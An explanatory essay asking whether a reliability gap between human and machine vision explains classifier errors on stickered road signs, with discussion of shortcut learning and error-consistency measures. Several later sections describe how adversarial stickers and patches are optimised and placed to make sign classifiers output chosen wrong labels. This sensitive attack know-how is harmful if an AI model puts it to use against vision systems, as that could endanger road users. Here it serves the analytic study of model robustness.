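# Does a Reliability Gap Between Human and Machine Vision Explain Errors on Stickered Signs and Hidden Objects?

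## The claim, and what it would take to establish it

Image recognition programs name what a photograph or video frame shows. They sort medical scans, label photo libraries and find road signs for cars. On ordinary photographs, the best of them caught up with people some years ago. The ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories, ended in 2017. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) note in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that 29 of the 38 teams in the last round exceeded 95 percent accuracy, which matched or surpassed human performance on the same dataset. Yet these programs can misread a sign with stickers on it, overlook a half-hidden object, or misname a familiar thing in an odd place, in pictures that give most people no trouble.

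A common explanation for errors in machine vision is that machines see differently from people. Three psychologists, Robbins, Daggett and Hout, presented it to a general audience in March 2026 in *AI doesn’t ‘see’ the way that you do*. They ask the reader to imagine a self-driving car approaching a vandalised stop sign. A human driver recognises the sign from its shape and context, but a system that relies on pixel patterns may group it with billboards or advertisements. The psychologists write that people organise what they see into objects, meanings and relationships, and that AI models organise it differently. This difference, in their words, "explains why AI sometimes fails in surprising ways".

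The stop sign is a thought experiment, and the article reports no trial of one. A photo caption states that stickers and graffiti "could serve as an adversarial attack", which conflates ordinary vandalism with deliberate attempts to make a model fail. An adversarial sticker is a visible printed pattern optimised, usually by computer search, to cause such failures. Researchers from four American universities tricked image classifiers with small physical changes to a stop sign, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, but a pattern chosen because it causes errors is a harsher test than ordinary graffiti. The error to be explained is one of recognition, which need not lead to a crash. Ismail (2026) points out in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that a self-driving car that cannot make out a stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake.

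### From pixels to an answer

The simplest image-recognition model is a classifier, which assigns a whole image to one category from a fixed list. A typical classifier takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each represented by three numbers for red, green and blue, so its input is about 150,000 numbers. These pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The last layer gives one score for each category. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

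Suppose the list holds only "stop sign", "billboard" and "kite", and an image scores 5, 3 and 1. The probabilities are roughly 87, 12 and 2 percent. If a sticker lowers the stop-sign score from 5 to 2 and leaves the others alone, "billboard" becomes the most probable label, at about 67 percent. The model cannot output "a stop sign with something stuck on it" unless that category is on the list.

The weights in those sums come from training. The program runs a labelled photograph through the model and computes a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a very large number of photographs. Because the penalty depends only on the label's probability, training can adjust the weights to use any pattern in the pixels that raises that probability, whether or not a person would call the pattern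 part of the object.

A toy experiment in Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrates the consequence. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. All three rules work equally well on new images with the same layout, so testing on such images cannot show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location. They call such a rule a shortcut. The example is deliberately artificial, and they note that the design of convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition,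 would have prevented this particular shortcut. They also cite a real case in which a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

Discussions of road signs and hidden objects also often involve detectors and vision-language models. A detector tries to find every object in a scene and give each a box and a category, so it can miss an object as well as mislabel it. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* describes an experiment in which a detector sometimes labeled an elephant as a sheep and sometimes missed it. A vision-language model learns from images and text together and answers questions about an image in words. TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target for hackers* explains that combining image recognition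 with language processing lets such a model read what a sign or label says. The meaning of words on a sticker may therefore affect its answer, which cannot happen with an ordinary sign classifier.

### Two meanings of the gap

The claim that machines see less reliably than people is distinct from the claim that they see differently, though popular accounts often conflate the two. A reliability gap is the rate at which people correctly recognise a set of images, minus the rate at which a model does so under comparable conditions. A strategy difference means that people and the model rely on different evidence in the image, whether or not their success rates differ.

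In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) show how engineers find reliability gaps in practice. They had about 2,000 people recognise images under eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur and changes of brightness, and estimated how far each alteration could go before human performance suffered. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on a scale of visual change where zero means no visible harm. They require that a model's accuracy within that range be no lower than its accuracy on the unaltered images, and they tested 13 classifiers against requirements of this kind. This is a sensible way to write a safety requirement, but engineers need to count the model's mistakes on images that people can still read to reveal the gap.

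That makes the gap useless as an explanation of those same mistakes. The circularity is plain in the arithmetic:

reliability gap = human accuracy − model accuracy = model error rate − human error rate

The reliability gap is the fact that models err more often than people, so it cannot explain why they do. A gap measured on one set of images may well predict errors on another, which would be useful to a buyer of such systems, but that prediction does not identify the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* illustrates the difference between describing and explaining with a bird guide, whose account of a species may be accurate and yet "merely descriptive".

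A difference in strategy can cause errors, since what a model relies on exists before any particular error and could have been otherwise. But it need not cause them. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compares strategies to sorting algorithms such as Quicksort and Mergesort, which take different steps but always return the same list. A different strategy can also accompany better results. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* reports models that are more accurate than people overall and still differ from them consistently. In the star-and-moon experiment, the location rule did no harm until the shapes moved. The errors came from the odd rule combined with a distribution shift (a difference between the images a model is trained on and those it is used on), and neither alone would have lowered the network's score.

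Robbins and colleagues avoid the circular argument by pointing to how models organise visual information and why training leads them to do so. But they sometimes use "organisation" to mean the cues a model uses, such as surface texture instead of shape, and sometimes to mean which categories it treats as alike. The remedy they favour, training on people's judgments of which two of three pictured objects are most similar, addresses the second. A model could use all the right cues and still group cats with elephants, so evidence about one kind of difference is not automatically evidence about the other.

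### The argument in three premises

Put as an argument, the explanation runs as follows.

1. People rarely make these errors when they and the models see the same images under comparable conditions.
2. Models make the errors because they rely on different evidence in the image.
3. Making a model's reliance more like people's reduces the errors.

Therefore the strategy difference explains the errors.

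Premise 1 depends largely on "comparable conditions". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does on a given occasion). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at objects that float unsupported than at objects resting on a surface. They expect things to fall, and may drop their toys only because their hands are clumsy. Machines and people also work under different constraints. Human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, whereas a digital image may be equally sharp all over. A classifier must choose from its list of labels, while a person can usually give any answer. A fair comparison requires evening out such constraints before concluding that either has better vision.

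A comparison can also be unfair because it overestimates human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses this bias, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation" in 2013, and defines it as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated conception of human competence. The stop-sign story contains a small instance, since it simply assumes that the driver recognises the sign every time, at any speed and in any light. Whether an error is surprising also depends partly on the observer's expectations, and people who expect too much of a system will find more of its failures strange. In *Human perception of AI capabilities*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated an AI system below themselves at classifying road signs, yet overestimated how well it would cope with maliciously altered ones.

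Premise 2 makes the causal claim, which a list of odd errors cannot support by itself. Firestone observes that two people can give radically different responses to one stimulus without any deep difference between their brains, and the same caution applies when comparing people with machines. Supporting the claim requires tests that show what a model uses. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* describes one, in which researchers keep covering parts of an image until they reach the smallest piece that still yields a confident answer. If the piece that makes a model answer "stop sign" is a tree branch, the model relies on evidence no driver would accept. That would establish a difference in strategy, but not that the difference causes the errors on stickered signs.

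Premise 3 provides a test of that causal claim, but it is easy to weaken without noticing. Robbins and colleagues suggest that a system attentive to shape might still mistake a hairless cat for a tiger, but would be unlikely to mistake it for an elephant. Such a system would make more sensible mistakes, but it might make just as many of them.

### What the explanation has to deliver

All three premises could be true even if the strategy difference accounted for only a small share of the errors. Besides fitting the known failures, a good explanation should predict which images machines will get wrong and how reducing the difference affects errors, and it should do both better than rival explanations.

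The demand for risky predictions comes from a related dispute. Bowers and colleagues object to researchers who infer that neural networks see as people do because the networks predict human responses well. They note that a digital clock predicts a mechanical clock perfectly but shares none of its workings, and they ask for controlled experiments that alter one feature at a time. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, gives the underlying principle that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method could hardly have exposed the claim as false. In the post's example, people and networks learn categories that depend on how an object's parts are arranged, and then see the same parts with what was above now below. People change their answer, but the network does not. Because the network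 could have changed its answer too, the result is evidence about what information it uses.

Bowers and colleagues applied this standard to claims that human and machine vision are alike. Claims that they differ can go untested just as easily, because "the model sees differently" fits every error a model could make.

In their reply, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) argue that a model of vision should both predict and explain, and warn that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's successes". An explanation of machine errors should therefore name the models it covers.

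Two imagined models, tested on 100 photographs of stop signs, illustrate the requirements. Sixty of the signs are clear, 20 have stickers, and 20 are partly behind branches. People get 95 right, and their five mistakes are all on signs that the branches almost cover. Model A gets 90 right, and its ten mistakes are all on signs behind branches, including the five that people miss. Model B also gets 90 right, but its mistakes are all on stickered signs. Both models have a reliability gap of five percentage points, so the gap does not show that stickers cause errors for B but not for A. Simple agreement is not much more informative, since A and B are both right on 80 photographs even though they never fail on the same one. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) makes the same point with two observers at 95 percent accuracy, who must agree on at least 90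 percent of images even if their errors never overlap. Researchers therefore use error consistency, which measures shared errors beyond what the accuracies alone would produce.

Suppose someone proposes that B relies on the white lettering where people rely on the eight-sided outline. Stickers over the letters should then cause B to fail, while stickers of the same size on the red border should not. If B fails wherever the stickers go, the proposal is wrong, even if B and people differ in some other respect. A's errors include all of the human ones, and it may need more of the sign in view than people do.

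If the proposal is right, changing B's strategy should also change its errors. The philosopher Woodward (1997) argues that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened had conditions been different. So the researcher retrains B to rely on the outline, confirms that it does, and shows it the stickered signs again. If the ten errors remain, the strategy difference was real but did not cause them. If they disappear, the cause could still be the additional pictures B saw during retraining, which may have included more stickered signs. To test this, the researcher needs a third model that starts as a copy of B and gets the same number of additional pictures, with the same number of stickers, but continues to rely on the lettering. If the copy improves as much as B did, the extra pictures explain B's improvement, rather than its switch to the outline.

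## How the gap is measured

Researchers usually compare people with image-recognition models by showing both the same pictures, offering both the same answer choices, and making the pictures gradually harder. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) used a protocol that members of the group kept for later tests. A person sees an image on a screen for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of visual noise for another 200 milliseconds, and then clicks on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair or knife.

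The short exposure is meant to match how the models work. A standard classifier processes an image in a single pass from the first layer to the last, but the brain also has connections from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. A fifth of a second allows one glance, and the noise, called a mask, limits the influence of those connections as much as this kind of experiment can.

The researchers also had to make the networks' answers comparable with people's. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog, while most people who see a German shepherd just say "dog". So for each of 16 everyday categories, the researchers added up a network's probabilities for all the narrow categories within it, then took the everyday category with the highest total as the network's answer. Random guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time.

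Each of the twelve experiments altered the images in one way, such as by blurring them, rotating them or adding noise, and most used several strengths. Plotting accuracy against strength gives one curve for people and one for each model. The reliability gap at any strength is the vertical distance between the human curve and a model's curve, so the plot shows whether the model is less accurate than people at every strength or only when the images are badly damaged.

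Most of the experiments had five or six participants, with 82,880 trials in total. The researchers compared the participants with three well-known networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. People and networks did about equally well when the images had their colours removed or swapped. People did slightly better at low contrast, and clearly better with noise, blur and rotation. On images with strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

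The researchers then trained new networks on distorted images. These networks consistently beat people on the distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. One was trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It did no better than chance on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. The gap depended heavily on what the networks had encountered in training. People coped with the distortions even though many were new to them too.

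### The best models catch up

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reports a larger round of tests from 2021, now known as model-vs-human. The tests involved 90 people, 85,120 trials, 52 models and 17 sets of altered images. Twelve sets reuse distortions from 2018. The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, outlines, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Several people saw each image, so researchers can compare errors image by image.

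This time the strongest models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred images and the images with conflicting shape and texture. Averaged over all the sets, Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, got 82.9 percent right, while ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million, got 55.9 percent. The amount of training data mattered more than the design of the network. These averages leave out the undistorted images and any condition in which people scored below 20 percent, because people who are only guessing are a poor standard for comparison.

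On this evidence, the first premise was true of the three networks tested in 2018 and false of the best models three years later, at least for distorted images that people see for a fifth of a second. But none of the 17 sets tests stickered signs or objects hidden behind other objects. The size of the distribution shift is also hard to know for models trained on huge private collections, which probably include many greyscale and low-contrast pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a newer test set for models trained on web-scale collections, and again tests people in a psychophysics laboratory.

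### Counting shared errors

The formula for error consistency, also called Cohen's kappa, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what their accuracies alone would produce. If one observer is right with probability p1, the other with probability p2, and their errors are unrelated, then:

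expected agreement = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

If two observers each classify the same 1,000 images and get 90 percent right, each makes 100 errors. Their expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they share 20 errors, each makes 80 alone, so they disagree on 160 images and agree on 840. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.11. If they share 55 errors, they disagree on 90 images, and kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.50.

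| Shared errors | Images on which they agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 820 | 0 |
| 20 | 840 | 0.11 |
| 55 | 910 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 |

Both observers score 90 percent in every row, so the reliability gap is zero throughout.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive way to interpret kappa. When two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the proportion of results that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap. At a kappa of 0.50, the second observer would copy half of the first one's results, including 50 of the 100 errors. The two would share another five errors by coincidence, for a total of 55.

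Kappa also differs between the two imagined models that each read 90 of 100 stop signs correctly. Model A, whose ten errors include all five that people made, has a kappa of 0.64 with people. Model B, which fails only on stickered signs, has a kappa of −0.07.

Geirhos and colleagues, who proposed this use of kappa in 2020, took zero as a sign of independent strategies and a positive value as a sign of similar ones. But kappa can also be positive because some images are harder for everyone. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 images are clear and 500 are blurred. Both observers get every clear image right and 80 percent of the blurred ones, and their errors on the blurred ones are unrelated. They will still share about 20 errors, which gives a kappa of 0.11 for the whole set, although kappa is zero for the blurred images alone. The model-vs-human tests reduce this problem by calculating kappa separately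 at each strength of distortion and then averaging.

The 2021 ranking by kappa is quite different from the ranking by accuracy. CLIP, an early vision-language model trained on 400 million images, had the highest kappa with people, at 0.28. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had a kappa of 0.17, lower than ResNet-50's 0.21. Kappa was higher between people than between people and the models.

Many of the networks made errors much more like each other's than like people's. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were trained on the same photographs, had a kappa of 0.74. ResNet-50 and a network of the same design trained on repainted photographs had a kappa of 0.44. The difference between the two pairs was larger on outlines, at 0.68 and 0.10, but almost disappeared on silhouettes. *Partial success* suggests that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same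 shortcuts. If so, much of the difference between their errors and human errors comes from the training pictures and could change if the pictures did.

### How far to trust a kappa score

Noisy Student's low score may be partly due to how kappa is calculated. Kappa cannot be high when two observers differ widely in accuracy. If a person gets 90 percent right and a model 60 percent, they must disagree on at least 30 percent of the images. Expected agreement is 0.58, so kappa cannot exceed (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.29, even if the model fails on every image that the person misses. If one observer makes no errors and the other makes some, kappa is always zero. A model that is more accurate than people can therefore seem unlike them just because it makes fewer errors. Klein and colleagues recommend images that people get right half the time, because kappa then equals the proportion of copied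 results, whatever the model's accuracy.

Kappa is also noisy. When two observers each make ten errors on 100 images, one more shared error can raise it from 0.44 to 0.56. To estimate the uncertainty, Klein and colleagues draw images at random from the real results, allowing repeats, to build a new set of the same size. They calculate kappa for that set and repeat the process many times. The middle 95 percent of the values forms the confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval still spans about 0.2 with 400 trials, which is roughly the difference between people and machines in the 2021 tests. Each condition in those tests contains 160 to 640 images.

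When Klein and colleagues applied the method to the 2021 data as a whole, they still found the main result, that people agreed more with each other than with the models. Many differences between models could no longer be established, as every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely models resemble the brain and human behaviour, any of the top ten could have been second on this measure. A new training method that raises a model's kappa by a few hundredths therefore may not have made its errors more like people's. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 trials per observer, and images on which accuracy is around 75 percent and no higher than 90 percent.

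### Newer models, same data

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (March 2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues reanalysed the human data from the 2021 tests with models that included several versions of CLIP and another vision-language model, BLIP. Amounts of blur and contrast loss can't be compared directly, so they put distortions on a common scale based on how much each one lowers human accuracy. They converted accuracy to log odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), subtracted the average for undistorted images from the average for distorted ones, and divided by the standard deviation for undistorted images. For example, if accuracy falls from 95 to 75 percent, the log odds fall from 2.94 to 1.10, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 the score is −3.7.

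The distortions fall into four groups, from practically harmless to so severe that people can only guess. Xu and colleagues leave the last group out of their comparison of models. In the mildest group, models were usually more accurate than people. On moderately damaged images, convolutional networks shared more errors with people than did vision transformers, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another. On badly damaged images the order reversed, which an average over all strengths would have concealed. When the damage was blur or noise, the convolutional networks' kappa with people fell almost to zero. The vision-language models stayed comparatively close to people on both moderately and badly damaged images, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another.

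They also checked which wrong answers people and models gave, something kappa does not measure. If a person mistakes a faint cat for a dog and a model mistakes it for an oven, kappa counts them as agreeing because both are wrong. At low contrast, people and models could largely agree on which images were too hard and still give different wrong answers.

Xu and colleagues conclude that people and models use different visual features. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) suggests a simpler explanation for some of the difference. Blurring or shrinking the test images greatly raises a model's kappa with people and its shape bias (how often it follows shape when shape and texture conflict). The blur that works best resembles the loss of detail in human vision at short exposures. Researchers had attributed the human-like scores of Imagen to its training in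 generating images, but the study offers the blurring effect as an alternative explanation. So a model may rely on different evidence in these tests partly because it receives fine detail that people cannot pick up in a fifth of a second.

CLIP and BLIP are several years older than the leading models of 2026, and some of the newest comparisons use other tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 1,667 adults and 19 models at judging whether portraits were real. The adults practised on four examples with feedback, and the models received the same four with labels. In June 2026, the best of 14 models were level with adults in their twenties and thirties. About four weeks later, five new models were tested, and frontier models had overtaken young adults. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026),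 recent models came close to the top-ranked people at describing scenes. A claim that machines see less reliably than people can evidently go out of date within weeks, though neither result shows how these models would do on distorted objects.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) scored answers to silhouettes by whether they were correct and by whether they matched the most common answer of ten people. Higher accuracy did not necessarily bring closer agreement with people.

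### Easy and hard pictures

The size of the gap also depends on how many hard pictures a test contains. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measure an image's difficulty as its minimum viewing time, the shortest exposure at which at least half of the people tested can recognise the object. They showed each image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for ten seconds, followed by a mask. Seven people saw each image at each duration and chose from 50 household objects, with no time limit on answering. They collected 200,382 judgments on 4,771 images.

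The images came from ImageNet and from ObjectNet, a set of photographs people took in their homes to avoid the regularities of pictures from the web. Models perform much worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but people do not. Both sets consist overwhelmingly of pictures that people recognise at a glance, and the researchers estimate that such pictures account for nearly 90 percent of a model's benchmark performance.

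An average score can hide a large reliability gap on hard images. Suppose a test has 900 easy images and 100 hard ones, and people get 98 percent of each group right. A model that gets 98 percent of the easy images right but 58 percent of the hard ones scores 94 percent overall. The gap is four points on the whole test and 40 points on the hard images. The scores from the last ImageNet challenge are averages of this kind.

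Most of the models that Mayo and colleagues tested were much less accurate on hard images. People who saw the images for ten seconds in a laboratory got nearly all of them right, including the hardest. CLIP came closest to the human pattern, while larger models in the other families improved mainly on easy images. Hard images were also easier to turn into adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by optimisation so that a model gets them wrong. Among images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, hard ones needed a smaller change than easy ones to make it fail.

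It is less clear what makes an image hard. Images that needed long viewing looked less typical, and more of them had poor lighting or something in front of the object. But existing human annotations for features such as pose and lighting did not correlate with viewing time. The researchers cropped each picture around its object, which removed most of the clutter, so the study provides little evidence about finding a sign in a busy street or recognising an object in an unusual context.

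### What makes a comparison unfair

People were far ahead of models on hard images when they had ten seconds to look. In the 2021 tests, people had a fifth of a second, and the best models were ahead on most distortions. The images also differed, but viewing time alone can change the result. A short exposure suits a comparison between one human glance and one pass through a network, but it would hide part of the gap if used to estimate how well drivers read signs, because drivers usually have longer. Giving people ten seconds and the model one pass is a reasonable way to measure practical reliability. But crediting the whole human lead to better visual features would overstate the gap in those features, because people also had time to look again and think.

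Unequal answer options can distort the result in either direction. If people choose among 16 categories and a model among 1,000, the model loses points for naming the wrong breed of terrier, which inflates the gap. If a vision-language model answers in its own words and the marker accepts "road sign" for a stop sign, the gap is hidden. Translating a model's answers into broader categories can also introduce a bias. If an image has no useful information, a network might spread its probabilities evenly over the 1,000 categories. Adding up the probabilities within each everyday category, as the 2018 study did, would then make the answer "dog", because ImageNet has so many dog breeds. The 2021 tests averaged them instead.

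Image resolution also affects the measured gap. In 2018, people often saw images of 256 by 256 pixels, while standard ImageNet networks take 224 by 224. The larger image can give people extra information and inflate the gap, so the 2021 tests used the smaller size for both. Even so, people may have seen less detail than the model received, because they sat 107 centimetres from an image less than six centimetres wide. If they did, the comparison understates their ability.

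Firestone's distinction between performance and competence applies to all these cases and to distraction. In the study of viewing times, laboratory participants were about ten percentage points more accurate at ten seconds than online participants, probably because they had fewer distractions. A researcher who compared a model only with the online group would underestimate human vision and might miss a real gap.

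Fatigue can do the same. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring. The 2021 participants had 320 practice trials, could rest after every 80 images, and could earn a bonus of up to 15 euros for accuracy. Models can underperform too. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that additional task demands can mask what a model can do. A model that recognises a sign but gives its answer in the wrong format may score zero, which inflates the gap.

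The choice of images can favour one side even when everything else is equal. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined a 2016 experiment by Ullman and colleagues. Ullman's team had cropped or coarsened photographs step by step until more than half of their participants could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) dropped by an average of 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for machine vision programs. The team concluded that human vision uses features that the programs lack. But they had selected the images based on where people fail, and a program may fail somewhere else. When other researchers selected images based on a network's failures, the network's accuracy dropped fairly sharply and human accuracy only a little. Funke and colleagues then selected images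 for the machine in a way that was closer to the original procedure for people, and the reported difference did not hold up.

Collections of machine errors have the opposite bias and can overstate the gap. ImageNet-A, for example, is a test set of photographs selected because they are difficult for models. If someone gathers 100 stickered signs because a particular model misread them, and people read 95 correctly, the gap on that set is 95 points, but it could be close to zero on the next 100 stickered signs along the road.

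## Stickers and graffiti on road signs

The best-known experiments on stickered signs used adversarial stickers, which are optimised to fool a model. Everyday road signs are more likely to carry band stickers, spray paint or dirt. The experimental results apply to these ordinary marks only if unoptimised stickers of a similar size also cause errors.

### Ordinary stickers

Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues tested this in 2022 in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*. They trained 11 classifiers of standard designs on about 50,000 photographs of German road signs in 43 categories. They then pasted images of ordinary-looking stickers onto photographs of five signs: a 30 km/h speed limit, yield, stop, no entry and children crossing. A program matched each sticker's brightness, contrast and blur to the photograph, because a crisp sticker on a blurry sign might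 cause errors for reasons that would never arise on a road.

When the program chose and placed the stickers at random, up to five stickers, covering as much as 20 percent of the sign, caused no significant drop in the networks' accuracy. Bayzidi and colleagues did not test people, but the result limits how large the reliability gap on such signs can be. If a network misreads 3 percent of randomly stickered signs, people can be at most three percentage points more accurate.

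Bayzidi and colleagues also looked for the worst places to put the same ordinary stickers. The more effective of their two methods tried every sticker at 100 random positions, kept the sticker and position that most harmed a network's answers, and then repeated the search for the next sticker. Two or three stickers in the centre of the children-crossing sign could reduce accuracy to nearly zero. On the speed limit sign, the stickers covered the digit 3, the only part that distinguishes a limit of 30 from one of 20 or 80.

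The stop sign held up best. It has a word spread across it and an eight-sided outline that no other sign in the collection shares, so the search found no single spot to cover. On this evidence, the vandalised stop sign that Robbins and colleagues ask readers to imagine is a poor example of a sign that stickers make hard to read.

The errors on the speed limit sign could occur even if people and networks used the same strategy. A person also needs to see the 3, and would have to guess if a sticker hid all of it. Stickers placed to defeat one network also badly impaired most of the others, which suggests that the networks depend on similar parts of a sign. Those parts seem to be the ones a driver would look at, but without a human test we can't be sure that people would do as badly, since they might recognise the digit from an edge that the sticker leaves showing.

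A vandal could also cover the 3 by chance, and one such case would barely change an average over 100 random arrangements. Bayzidi and colleagues did not test fluorescent stickers, which a camera might record as a glaring patch on a dark background, and their results do not cover dirt or spray paint.

### Stickers designed to cause errors

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, a team from four American universities and Samsung, made the best-known adversarial stickers for road signs. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), they built two sign classifiers, neither of which came from a car. One was a small network that sorted 17 common types of American sign and got 91 percent of its test photographs right. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and got 95.7 percent right.

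To design an adversarial sticker, Eykholt and colleagues adjusted its colours to make a chosen wrong label more probable, without changing the classifier's weights. For the American classifier, they chose "Speed Limit 45". They had full access to both networks, so they could calculate how each small colour change would affect the output.

A pattern that works in one photograph may fail from a few steps further back. The search therefore scores each candidate on many views of the sign, including real photographs from different distances and angles and digitally cropped, brightened or tilted copies. It averages the penalties across these views. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 99 percent from close up but 1 percent from far away, while another gives it 70 percent from both distances. If the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, the first pattern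 averages 2.31 and the second 0.36. The search therefore selects the second pattern, which is less effective close up but works at both distances.

Two further constraints make the result usable on a physical sign. A digital stencil, called a mask, limits the changes to chosen areas of the sign, because nobody can control the background. Eykholt and colleagues shaped the mask like graffiti so that passers-by would ignore the result. An extra penalty in the search discourages colours that a printer can't reproduce.

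The researchers stuck the resulting black and white pieces on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. The American classifier classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph. They then filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8 percent of the frames they sampled from the video. It classified the sign correctly in every test without stickers. A sticker design for the German classifier produced "Speed Limit 80" in 80 percent of the stationary photographs and 87.5 percent of the drive-by frames.

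In some of these errors, the wrong label only narrowly beat "Stop." From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the American classifier gave the wrong label a probability of 37 percent and "Stop" 31 percent, but from 10 feet away and straight ahead, it gave "Speed Limit 45" 77 percent. A second design, with stickers that spelled LOVE and HATE, produced the intended error from 10 of the 15 positions.

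Eykholt and colleagues did not run the most obvious control, which was to try random stickers of the same size and shape. But random marks would be very unlikely to make the classifier give the same preselected label from every viewing position, so the pattern itself must have mattered. The method also works beyond small sign classifiers. A single sticker made Inception-v3, a standard network for classifying everyday objects, label a microwave as a phone in nine out of ten photographs.

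The stickers worked better because the researchers cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign filled the picture, as it had during the search. When they made the cropping partly random, the rate of the chosen wrong label fell to about 70 percent for the American classifier and 60 percent for the German one. Both still gave some wrong answer at least 90 percent of the time. The experiment also skipped finding the sign in the scene, which a car has to do before reading it.

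Also in 2017, Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a printed pattern meant to cause errors wherever it appears in a picture, at any size or rotation, without being tailored to a particular object. Bayzidi and colleagues made their own versions of the patch and of Eykholt's stickers. They filmed these on real signs from a moving car, along with ordinary stickers in the worst positions they had found, and tested two or three networks on each sign. The table gives the percentage of frames the networks read correctly.

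| Sign | No stickers | Ordinary stickers in the worst positions | Eykholt's method | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 98 | 1 | 29 | 100 |
| Yield | 100 | 3 | 67 | 99 |
| Stop | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No entry | 100 | 5 | 72 | 100 |
| Children crossing | 100 | 1 | 1 | 99 |

The patch covered more of the signs than either of the others but had almost no effect. Bayzidi and colleagues conclude that covering important features matters more than adding a conspicuous pattern, and that Eykholt's method partly worked in their test because it happened to cover such features. That may be true of these networks, but it can't explain why a stop sign with "STOP" still legible was classified as a speed limit sign in the original experiment. Their copies may also have been weaker than the originals. Whatever the reason such patterns work, the two experiments together show that a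 sticker's success depends heavily on the network.

### What people read and expect

None of these experiments showed the signs to people, so none measured how reliably people read them. Eykholt and colleagues relied instead on the plausible everyday observation that drivers ignore graffiti.

In a study involving Old Dominion University, Garcia and colleagues showed people altered road signs but asked only for opinions. They took 22 photographs of 11 kinds of sign and made three altered versions of each: one with faint noise that people can hardly see, one with a visible adversarial pattern, and one with its pixels scrambled. The 166 people whose answers they analysed saw all 88 images twice. In one round they rated their agreement with statements such as "I think this image shows a 'stop' sign" on a scale from 1 to 7. In the other they rated whether "the current AI technology" would classify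 the image that way.

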